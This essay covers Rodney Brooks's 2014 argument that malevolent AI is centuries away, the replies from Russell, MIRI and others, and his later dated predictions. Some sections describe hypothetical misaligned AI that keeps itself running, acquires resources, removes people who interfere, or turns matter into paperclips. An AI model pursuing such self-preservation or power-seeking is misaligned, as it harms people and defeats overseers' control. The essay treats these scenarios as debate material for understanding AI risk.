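# Rodney Brooks's "Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat" (2014)

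## What Brooks argued in November 2014

The roboticist Rodney Brooks posted the short essay "Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat" on the blog of his company, Rethink Robotics, in November 2014. Brooks told readers to stop worrying about malevolent AI, meaning machines that understand people and intend to harm them. He thought such machines were probably centuries away, and that people feared them because they had misread a real but limited advance in machine learning. *Some AI items* (2014), a blog entry from the following month, dates the post to 10 November, which fits a report by the technology news site Motherboard that it went up on a Monday. The robotics site Robohub republished the essay the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014).

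Brooks had by then spent three decades building robots. According to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, he earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1981, joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, and from 1997 to 2007 directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then that lab's larger successor, CSAIL. He became known in the 1980s for robots about as intelligent as insects, which combined simple behaviours and reacted directly to their surroundings. Earlier robots had planned each move from an internal symbolic description of the world. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba floor cleaner, in 1990 and Rethink Robotics, which sold a two-armed factory robot named Baxter, in 2008. He therefore had a commercial interest in how the public felt about robots, as well as long experience of how little robots could do. MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL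 director's fear* (2014), citing a magazine profile, reported that his own worry that autumn was that the world would not have enough robots.

### The alarm of 2014

Brooks began by complaining about a "spate of articles in the mainstream press" and "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He named none of these people, so any list of his targets must be inferred, though the warnings circulating at the time are easy to find.

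In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals, even if it wished no one ill. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, seventeen days before Brooks's post, Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". He called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and suggested national and perhaps international oversight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

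The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had also warned about AI. In *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article that The Independent ran on 1 May, they wrote that to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They saw no physical law against machines that compute better than brains do, and they thought machines of superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve their own design. In the long term, they wrote, the impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted a slightly different wording on 22 April, so the text was in circulation before May.

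Hawking's most famous remark on the subject came too late for Brooks to have been answering it. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying in an interview that developing full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The interview aired three weeks after Brooks's post, on 2 December, a date that AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) confirms. It was Motherboard that set Brooks against Musk and Hawking by name. Musk fits the phrase "in tech but not AI" well, but Hawking was not in tech, and Russell, who co-wrote an AI textbook, was in AI.

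Brooks treated the fear of AI as an old one, tracing it through the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *I, Robot* (2004). In each film, a computer decides that it cannot trust humans to run things and starts killing them.

### What deep learning leaves out

Brooks argued that people alarmed about AI were mistaking progress in one part of the field for progress in the whole. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as labelling images or cleaning floors. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Every AI system in use in 2014 was narrow, and Brooks still called AI systems "very narrow tools" in a later video that The Robot Report quoted.

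The recent progress had come from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple numerical units on examples. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whom Brooks cites in the post, described the training in an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. The last layer produces an output, and a signal then travels back through the layers and changes all the weights. After enough rounds, the outputs come close to the ones the designers wanted.

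Brooks accepted that the method worked. He wrote that it let machines "know" (the quotation marks are his) whether an image showed a cat, or what was about to fail in a jet engine as the temperature at one sensor rose. He described the machines as telling classes of input apart and fitting curves to time-series data.

The cat was probably an allusion to a Google experiment described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011). The researchers trained a large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then tested whether single units had learned to respond to particular things. One unit distinguished cat faces from unrelated pictures with a recognition rate of 74.8%, and another recognized human bodies at a rate of 76.7%. The researchers concluded that the network had learned "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies".

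Brooks argued that a category that merely "correlates with cats" falls well short of a concept. Someone who grasps "catness" also knows how it differs from "dogness", and knows that cats and dogs are far more similar to each other than to a salamander. Deep learning, he wrote, did little to supply that understanding, and it did not give a machine any intent, overarching goals or "wants". He added that the machine could not explain how it knew a thing, work out what followed from it, tell when the knowledge applied, or consider what would be the case if it were false. On this account, a network that flags an overheating engine does not know what an engine is for or what happens to an aircraft that loses one.

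### What malevolence would require

Brooks called a machine with its own intentions and wants "volitional", and he allowed that a volitional AI might be "deeply benevolent or malevolent". He also called such an AI sentient, but didn't say what sentience would add. He wrote that a malevolent machine would need everything that deep learning lacked "and then some". It would have to intend harm and understand human goals, motivations and behaviour. Later in the essay, he added that it would also need a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" that could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.

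Much of the argument's force comes from requiring all of these things together. If a dangerous machine must have all of them, slow progress on any one is enough to keep it far off. Brooks thought progress was slow on every one, and he used the robots he knew best as evidence.

Brooks suggested that the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition and intention in the world. Most others worked in completely repetitive surroundings or had a human operator deciding their actions second by second. A Roomba comes out on a schedule and finds its way around even if someone has moved the furniture. It slows down near obstacles and has three ways of detecting a stair edge. It also has what he called a rudimentary understanding of dirt. When an acoustic sensor in the suction system picks up debris, the robot stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise drops below a set threshold.

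Brooks wrote that a Roomba about to bump into a person treats the person like any other obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognise humans as a special category and have expectations about them. He added that a Roomba doesn't know that people have anything to do with the dirt, that its job is to clean their houses, or that houses exist.

Brooks considered Baxter a little less intentional than the Roomba, though more dexterous and more aware of people. A worker trains it to do a task, which it then repeats. It has some common sense about the job. If the part it is carrying to a box is no longer in its hand, it stops moving towards the box. It expects certain forces on its arms and reacts when they differ, so it can seat parts in fixtures, and can stop and back away after hitting someone. But its "very limited ontology", the short list of kinds of thing it can tell apart, puts the person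 in its way and the person who trained it in unconnected categories.

Brooks wrote that "no one is really trying" to connect robots like these to a system with wide knowledge, such as Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He explained that the technical difficulties were enormous and poorly understood, and that nobody yet knew what the benefits would be. He was more favorable toward "cloud robotics", in which many robots pool what they learn so that each can use it, but wrote that it mainly gave machine learning larger data sets without connecting it to the other parts of intelligence.

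The problem of connecting a machine's internal symbols to the things they stand for is called the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings in a formal symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". A program can store the sentence "cats are mammals" and use it to answer questions correctly even though nothing in the program connects the word "cat" to any animal. The person reading the screen supplies the meaning. Brooks wrote that researchers had known of the problem for decades but had made little progress on it and had felt little demand from applications to solve it.

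Brooks gave two examples of how far researchers had got with collecting knowledge by hand. In the Cyc project, Doug Lenat and a team of researchers had been writing millions of carefully crafted logical sentences to record the common sense people pick up in childhood. Brooks said the project was twenty years old, but it began in 1984, so it was already thirty. He called the effort heroic and said that it had not led to an AI system that could master "even a simple understanding of the world". Pushpinder Singh at MIT had tried to go faster by asking the public. Visitors to the Open Mind Common Sense website typed in plain English statements or sorted the shapes of objects, and Singh's software mined millions of relationships from what they entered. Brooks wrote that both collections had been useful to many research projects, but that researchers were still struggling to do anything "game changing"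 with them.

### Computing power and brains

Many people who expected human-level AI soon were relying on Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Brooks answered with an analogy from flight. People had been flying winged machines for more than a century, but Russ Tedrake's group at MIT had only very recently got one to perch on a branch, which Brooks reckoned some bird somewhere does "at least every microsecond".

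Perching is difficult because the airflow is hard to predict. An airliner keeps its wings within a few degrees of level, where the air flows smoothly and engineers can predict it. A bird coming in to perch tilts its wings back so sharply that the flow breaks up into large vortices. This is called stall, and it can make an ordinary aeroplane fall. MIT News described in 2010 how Tedrake and a doctoral student, Rick Cory, got round the problem with a single-motor foam glider. They built a mathematical model of the glider in stall and used it to compute a path to the perch for each of a range of launch conditions. Because the model was imperfect, a glider that simply followed the computed instructions missed the perch completely. So they added corrections that pushed the glider back towards its path, and calculated how large an error the corrections could absorb. That margin formed a kind of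 tube around each path. With enough tubes packed side by side, a glider that drifted out of one would enter another, and it only had to follow the command for the tube it was in.

The earlier version of the glider depended on cameras on the walls and a computer on the ground. Conner-Simons (2014) reported in *A charging solution for delivery drones* that by June 2014 the group had put the sensors and electronics on board, and the glider could hook itself onto a power line in moderate wind.

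Brooks concluded that the advance had come from mathematical understanding, not from "pouring more computation onto flying". He acknowledged that Moore's law had helped with engineering software such as MATLAB. It may have helped more than that, since Tedrake was still waiting in 2010 for small processors powerful enough to run the controls on board. But a faster chip would have been no use without a method for handling stall. Brooks thought it just as unlikely that extra computation would "magically" produce machines that had intentions and understood the world.

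Brooks then raised a more philosophical possibility, that brains are not computers at all. In the 1930s Alan Turing based his model of abstract computation on human "computers", the clerks who followed simple rules to do calculations for physicists and ballistics experts. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used very abstract models of neurons to show how hardware might carry out computation. At that time, the brain was a metaphor for computing. Brooks wrote that the metaphor flipped over the following 65 years, until people treated the computer as the model of the brain and devoted enormous resources to "whole brain simulations". He answered "Maybe, but perhaps not" to the question of whether computation and brains really are the same thing. The rest of his argument does not depend on the answer, because a brain could be a computer and still take centuries to understand.

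Brooks wrote that if someone showed him a simulated brain of a simple worm that produced all the worm's behaviours, he "might start to believe" that a simulation of the human cerebral cortex had any chance of succeeding within 50 years, and then only with extreme luck.

Brooks cited Jordan's interview for support. By his account, Jordan had explained that even machine learning lacked a solid science of when its classifications are accurate, and had politely cast doubt on claims that full brain emulation was near. Gomes quotes Jordan as saying that neuroscience would need "decades or even hundreds of years to understand the deep principles". That estimate was for understanding the brain, not for building AI. In the same interview, Jordan said that deep learning's most successful algorithm came from a step away from imitating neurons. Jordan also objected to how the magazine had presented him,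 but the objection that Domagoj (2014) relayed in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* was about big data, which Jordan did not consider a delusion.

### "Most likely, centuries"

Brooks concluded that each thing a malevolent AI would need called for much harder innovations than landing a winged vehicle on a branch. He thought these would take a lot of deep thinking by thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries". Near the start of the essay, he gave the timescale as "the next few hundred years".

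He also wrote that the science of AI had "hardly yet been started" and that its time scale was "a completely open question". He contrasted it with settled science, such as evolution, climate change and the safety of vaccines. As evidence he cited *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. Brooks drew on its findings that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and that predictors in every period tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) later traced the first finding to a spreadsheet error. Brooks was pleased that the study came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which "itself has researchers worrying about evil AI". He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", but did not explain why this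 would not apply to his own estimate of centuries.

Brooks predicted that "if we are spectacularly lucky", the next 30 years (to 2044) would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". Robots with that kind of AI would be useful tools and probably would not be aware of people "in any serious way". He therefore called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". He wanted the effort to go into building better AI, which he expected to bring benefits at every step. Robots would spread through homes, farms, hospitals and offices until people wondered how they had ever lived without them, as they already did about their phones.

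## How critics and supporters replied in 2014 and 2015

Readers tired of killer-robot stories welcomed Brooks's post, as did some who rejected its conclusion. A writer at Motherboard called it "an excellent case" against fear-mongering but added that Brooks was "still wrong". The writer complained that Brooks and Musk had both ignored the most immediate harms, including killer drones and the jobs that robots like Baxter might take from low-paid workers. Brooks had mentioned workplace robots only as something to look forward to.

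Wei, in *Human-level AI always 25 years away*, quoted Brooks at length and highlighted the finding that people keep expecting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. Wei suggested that people settle on 25 years for any technology that looks plausible but not imminent.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI, commenters partly agreed with Brooks. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one found him "a little glib" and would not rule out a surprise breakthrough within 25 years, but agreed with most of the post and thought safety research was "probably mostly premature". Another also expected human-level AI to be far off, but did not see that as a reason to relax, because starting early would improve the chances of making it safe. A third agreed that nobody was likely to build an intentionally evil AI, but wrote that Brooks had not directly addressed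 machines that simply do not care about people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied to Brooks in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. MIRI first praised his "excellent job dispelling common myths" about the state of the field, then objected that he had barely addressed Bostrom's ideas. Brooks had never said he was answering Bostrom, so this objection matters less than MIRI's arguments about the danger itself.

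Other replies appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas. On 14 November, four days after Brooks's post, Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier thought that AI techniques were useful but that the quasi-religious story around them was harmful, partly because it hid the work of people, such as translators, whose data the programs relied on. The site's founder, John Brockman, invited comments, and both Brooks and Stuart Russell contributed.

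### Uncertainty about dates

Kaj Sotala, co-author of the study of AI predictions that Brooks had cited, replied in a blog comment that MIRI later quoted. Sotala found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, confidently treated human-level AI as too distant to worry about. Sotala instead took the study to mean that "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction".

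Armstrong and Sotala had taken their 95 dated predictions from a larger database of 257. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. The two researchers classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. Wei wrote that all the predictions fell in this range, but it was only the most common answer, covering about a third of them, and experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years.

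Armstrong and Sotala also explained why they expected poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI don't get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind", progress that comes from a known kind of work, from insight, which depends on new ideas. People can estimate grind fairly well. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when they wrote, and they asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved. Brooks's forecast depended on insight, since he denied that more computing power would be enough. By the study's reasoning, his "centuries" needed a very wide margin of error.

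Grace's 2016 correction removed part of the evidence Brooks had relied on. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently sorted the predictions by a spreadsheet column that recorded how people arrived at a date, not whether they were experts. One entry, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them, separating AGI researchers from other AI researchers.

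| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups look different, which undercuts the claim that experts and laypeople make similar predictions. Nearly a quarter of the AI researchers' predictions in the table lay more than 75 years ahead, so Brooks was not alone in expecting a long wait, though the table doesn't show that those predictions were better. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published Grace's correction, noted that when predictions differ by a century or so, many of them must be inaccurate, but the whole spread may still be informative.

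Human-level AI could be "most likely, centuries" away and still have a substantial chance of arriving within decades. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is certain to arrive within 300 years and is equally likely to arrive in each of them. The chance that it takes more than a century is then two in three, but the chance that it arrives within 30 years is 30/300, or 10%. That is too large to justify telling everybody to relax if the consequences could be grave.

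Brooks could answer that the years are not equally likely, because a malevolent AI would need several difficult capabilities at once. If an understanding of the world, dexterity and an understanding of people each had an independent 10% chance of arriving within 30 years, the chance of getting all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That would justify much of his confidence. However, the chance would be much higher if one discovery supplied several of the three, or if a machine could be dangerous without having them all.

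Russell answered with a case from physics in which an insight came much sooner than an authority expected. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction set off by neutrons. Russell concluded that the time between such a dismissal and the breakthrough may sometimes be measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". Szilard demonstrated uranium fission more than five years later, in March 1939, and the result convinced him that the world was "headed for grief". The case shows that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens.

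MIRI took up Brooks's own example, flight. It argued that someone in 1850 who knew about all the failed attempts at heavier-than-air flight would have had grounds to doubt that it would come within 60 years, but no good grounds for saying it was centuries away. MIRI allowed that people worrying about AI might instead be in the position of someone looking ahead to aeroplanes from 1750.

Musk made the opposite forecast that same month in a comment on Edge that soon disappeared. The LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text. Musk wrote that he did not mean narrow AI, and that people without direct exposure to groups like the AI company DeepMind had no idea how fast progress was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". Some readers doubted that he had written the comment, but Bednar reported that Musk's representatives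 had confirmed it. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he had meant to email it privately to Brockman.

Sotala's objection applies to Musk as much as to Brooks. Musk's five-year and ten-year deadlines fell in November 2019 and November 2024. A later commenter in the thread counted the five-year forecast as wrong. The ten-year forecast is harder to score because Musk did not define "seriously dangerous". One reader was willing to count large job losses, or bots that could pass the tests websites use to block them, as meeting that description.

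MIRI did not share Musk's timetable. Its *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom and MIRI's writer both thought later dates deserved more weight than the survey gave them. They disagreed with Brooks about how sure anyone could be of the timing, and about what sort of machine to worry about.

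### Harm without ill will

Brooks had asked what a machine would need in order to be evil. Russell and MIRI replied that a machine could be dangerous without being evil. They were worried about what is now usually called misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its makers or users want. Malevolent AI is at most a small part of that category.

Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions that are expected to score well on an objective, which a human designer presumably supplies. Human values are hard to write down, so the objective may leave out things people care about. Russell wrote that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values.

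A hypothetical program divides 100 units of water a day between a farm's fields and a river. Its objective is the size of the harvest, which grows a little with every extra unit the fields get. Because the objective depends only on the water for the fields, the best plan gives them all 100 units and leaves the river dry. This harms the fish, even though harming them is not part of the objective. If the program started with 60 units for the fields and 40 for the river and could move only five, the river would keep 35, so the damage grows with the program's power to carry out its best plan.

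The designer could add a rule that the river must get at least 40 units a day. But the program might then release all 40 in a single hour because that suited the irrigation schedule, and the fish would still die. Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because nothing pushes an omitted variable to an extreme if it doesn't compete with the objective. Water is scarce in the example, and the same is true of land, energy and most other things a very capable system could use.

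Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both would help with its assigned task. MIRI gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning everything available into computers and removing people who might interfere. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals, meaning steps useful for almost any final goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected on Edge that fears of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being clever is not the same as wanting power. MIRI agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, but replied that an AI could seek power as a means to its goal without valuing power for its own sake.

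The philosopher John Searle made the strongest claim for the importance of consciousness. In a review of Bostrom's book, he argued that computers without consciousness have no real motives, so it was unrealistic to think they would set out on their own to destroy people. MIRI replied with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. On Searle's account, Deep Blue did not literally play chess, but a person trapped on a giant chessboard who had to beat it to survive would still be in danger. The danger would depend on which outcomes the machine tended to bring about and how good it was at doing so. MIRI conceded that a machine might need consciousness to plan as well as people do. In that case consciousness would affect when such machines could exist, but they still wouldn't need to hate anyone to be dangerous.

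The possibility that an indifferent machine could do harm is a serious problem for Brooks's wording, because he had dismissed only AI that would be "intentionally evil to us". His own Roomba, for example, is indifferent to people and is harmless because it is weak.

Yet Brooks could drop malice from his list of requirements and keep most of the others. To cause worldwide harm despite human resistance, an indifferent machine would still need to understand how the world works and anticipate what people would do. Deep Blue's programmers supplied the fixed rules of chess, but MIRI granted that a machine acting in the open world would have to learn the rules of different environments for itself. Russell explained why a very capable optimiser would be dangerous, but his argument doesn't establish how soon anyone could build one.

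Dexterous hands are the weakest item left on Brooks's list. In his Edge talk, Lanier gave a reason to care about physical equipment: if cheap assassination drones were killing people, it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled them. MIRI answered that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their "actuators", the parts that act on the physical world. MIRI also described how faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million. The software had no hands and no understanding of people, so the case shows that software can do harm without malice or a body. It does not show that software could threaten humanity, because this software was narrow and the loss fell on one company.

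### Whether to prepare early

Brooks inferred from his long timescale that worrying was a waste of time. MIRI replied that this didn't follow even if the timescale was right. It would be little consolation, MIRI wrote, to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away. The order in which the two arrive matters more than the date. With these illustrative numbers, people could build AGI for fifty years before they could make it safe, unless someone had sped up the safety work beforehand.

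MIRI had some reason to expect safety research to lag behind. It quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that research into new capabilities usually outpaces research into securing them. Inventors find security uninteresting until they know the capability is possible, and companies see it as a cost that brings in no revenue. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, made a similar complaint that newspaper pieces dwelling on the limits of present AI often miss Bostrom's point that the safety problem may be hard enough to deserve research decades in advance.

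A defender of Brooks could reply that nobody can make a technology safe without knowing how it will work. Fisher's remark partly supports this, since it is hard to secure something before anyone knows what it is. Brundage, who admired Bostrom's book, wrote that none of its better solutions was detailed enough to put into practice soon. Even the LessWrong commenter who wanted an early start agreed that much of the work would have to wait until researchers knew which approaches to AGI were promising.

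MIRI pointed to cryptographers, who were already designing codes to withstand quantum computers that did not yet exist. The cryptographers had a precise theory of what a quantum computer could do, but nobody in 2015 had a comparable theory for human-level AI. Early work on AI safety could still be useful at a more general level. Russell's point about omitted variables holds for any strong optimiser, however it is built, and Brundage thought Bostrom was good at showing why simple safeguards would fail.

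The value of an early start also depends on how quickly AI would improve once it neared human level. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow soon afterwards, as machines took over improving machines, leaving little time to learn from mistakes. Brundage cited two doubters, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with "no one place to improve it", so no single project was likely to race far ahead of the rest of the world. Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit machines as it limits people. If either was right, engineers would have more chance to fix problems as they appeared, and Brooks's advice to get on with building better AI would carry less risk.

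Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, admitted in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that the case was unsettled. He wrote that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of research, or that the world might deal with them as it had dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He still expected AI safety to require several decades of research and coordination.

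The effort Brooks objected to was small. MIRI estimated in November 2014 that only a handful of people were working on the safety of advanced AI, compared with thousands on climate change. Musk then gave $10 million for such research, according to Brundage, and $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

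## What Brooks has written since, from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Brooks answered Edge's annual question, which was about machines that think, with *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. The essay explains more fully why he thought people overestimated AI. When people see a machine do one thing well, he wrote, they credit it with the general competence that a person would need to do the same thing. This inference usually works for people. For example, anyone who can say that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby and work out how to pick it up.

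Brooks explained that an image-labelling network of the time gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, but could not rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture belonged to the same baby. It might have learned to detect eyes and feet without learning where they go, so a jumble of body parts could pass as a baby. Chess programs on laptops already outranked every human player in history, yet none could explain why a move was good, except by showing that it left the opponent with worse options.

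Brooks concluded that fears of AI "either conquering humans or making them irrelevant" were "not even remotely well grounded". This went further than the 2014 post, which had dismissed only the fear of intentionally evil AI. His distinction between performance and competence is a good reason to doubt that general ability is close, because success at one task is weak evidence of general ability, but it gives less reason to feel safe, as MIRI's example of Deep Blue suggests.

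### Seven mistakes about the future

Brooks extended the argument in a September 2017 blog post, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, and *MIT Technology Review* published an edited version the next month. He sorted predictions about AI into four groups: human-level AI; the "Singularity", in which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding; machines with misaligned values; and machines that hate people. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle, though people might not be clever enough to build it.

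The third group covers the danger that Russell and MIRI had accused him of leaving out. Brooks quoted an unnamed proponent's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and that invents incredible technologies to turn all the matter it can reach into them. He replied that no such program could ever exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing.

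But a machine could understand that trouble and still be indifferent to it. Brooks accepted that weak systems pursue badly chosen objectives. After he bought an airline ticket, websites showed him advertisements for tickets to the same city, which he blamed on "poorly designed evaluation functions". He did not explain why the designers of stronger systems would avoid the same error.

He also rejected the proponent's remedy, a mathematical proof that an AI's goals match people's. He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers, and that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". The first point is a serious objection to relying on proof. The comparison with horses is less reassuring, because a horse is stronger than its rider but can't plan better than its rider.

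Of the seven mistakes, Brooks linked four most closely to fears of AI or of runaway self-improvement:

- **Imagining magic.** If someone handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he could not guess its limits. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks complained that people who feared AI kept telling him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, which he could neither test nor refute. But if the properties of such a machine are "completely unknown", as he wrote, nobody can be sure that it would be harmless either.
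- **Exponentials.** The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. Growth had stopped once a device could hold anybody's music collection. Brooks called the success of deep learning an "isolated event" thirty years in the making, with no law to say when the next would come.
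- **Hollywood scenarios.** Films drop one new invention into an otherwise unchanged world. Brooks expected "really grumpy" machines long before murderous ones, and merely annoying machines before those, so that people would have time to adjust both the machines and their surroundings.
- **Speed of deployment.** Factories were still running on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and Tesla was hiring technicians to look after them. Brooks thought people would be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades", which made the paper-clip story a "nutty fantasy".

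The Hollywood argument is the best of the four as an answer to people worried about misaligned AI, because it explains how engineers might catch problems early. It works only if each fault appears while the machine is still weak enough to correct. The deployment argument applies mainly to hardware. Brooks noted in the same essay that web companies release new software almost hourly, because another copy costs next to nothing.

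In the week of 18 December 2017, Brooks wrote about regulation in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*. He pointed out that astronauts had reached the Moon without AI or machine learning, and that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without them too. He argued that anyone who disliked such weapons should work to ban what they do. He also challenged supporters of regulation to name one person who would have to behave differently under their rules, and to explain how that would make the world safer. He said he had seen no explicit proposal. His argument relied on the AI of 2017 being "not particularly powerful", so it does not automatically extend to systems that can do things no other technology can.

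A few months later, in an essay on the origins of AI, Brooks said he wanted to stop people worrying about "imminent super intelligent AI". He ridiculed a research institute in the eastern San Francisco Bay Area working on the mathematics of making human-level AI safe. The description fits MIRI, whose study of predictions he had praised in 2014. He counted 93 publications since 2001, dismissed 36 as forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and wrote that nobody had used any of the rest. He also told journalists not to come back in ten years to ask where human-level AI was, because it wasn't coming soon.

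### The dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a set of forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel up to 1 January 2050. He promised to review them every year. In these forecasts, NET 2030 means no earlier than 2030, BY 2030 means by that date, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday.

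To choose a date, Brooks asked how developed a technology was. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a long way off, and if only prototypes existed, he still expected a long wait. He then allowed for slow adoption. For example, engineers had defined a new addressing system for the internet by 1996, yet in 2014 the old one still carried 99% of the traffic. Brooks admitted that his own method would have led him to predict a full switch by about 2010.

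These entries bear most directly on the 2014 post. The last column gives his comments up to January 2026.

| What Brooks was predicting | Date given in 2018 | His later comment |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Arrived in 2023, as LLMs |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Laboratory: NET 2023; in use: 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
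| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 "(I hope!)" | Very slow progress |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | None |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | None |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's, as a six-year-old understands people | NIML | None |

Brooks used "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, as he thought every day did for the AI systems of 2018. NET 2030 means only that the mouse-level system won't arrive before 2030, so the forecast is not necessarily more hopeful than the lizard he had offered for 2044. He also did not repeat "most likely, centuries" for human-level AI. In the entry about a six-year-old's understanding, he ruled out only an arrival before 2050, which is a far weaker claim. He did mention centuries in the 2017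 essay, but there he was advising people who hoped to upload their minds to put off dying for "another couple of centuries".

### How Brooks marks his own predictions

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his eighth annual review, Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He reviewed them again in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) and settled seven early, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. For the two about robots, he was sure that nobody would deploy one to help elderly people wash and get out of bed before 2028, or one to carry parcels from a van into a house, because he had seen no real progress on either in eight years.

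Both of those are NET predictions, which fail only if the event happens before the given date. A forecast of "NET 2030" stays correct even if nobody ever builds the machine, so a list of NET dates can never show that its author was too optimistic. Of the robot and AI abilities in the 2018 list, only dexterous hands have a BY date, and the conversational agent is dated 2025 with no label.

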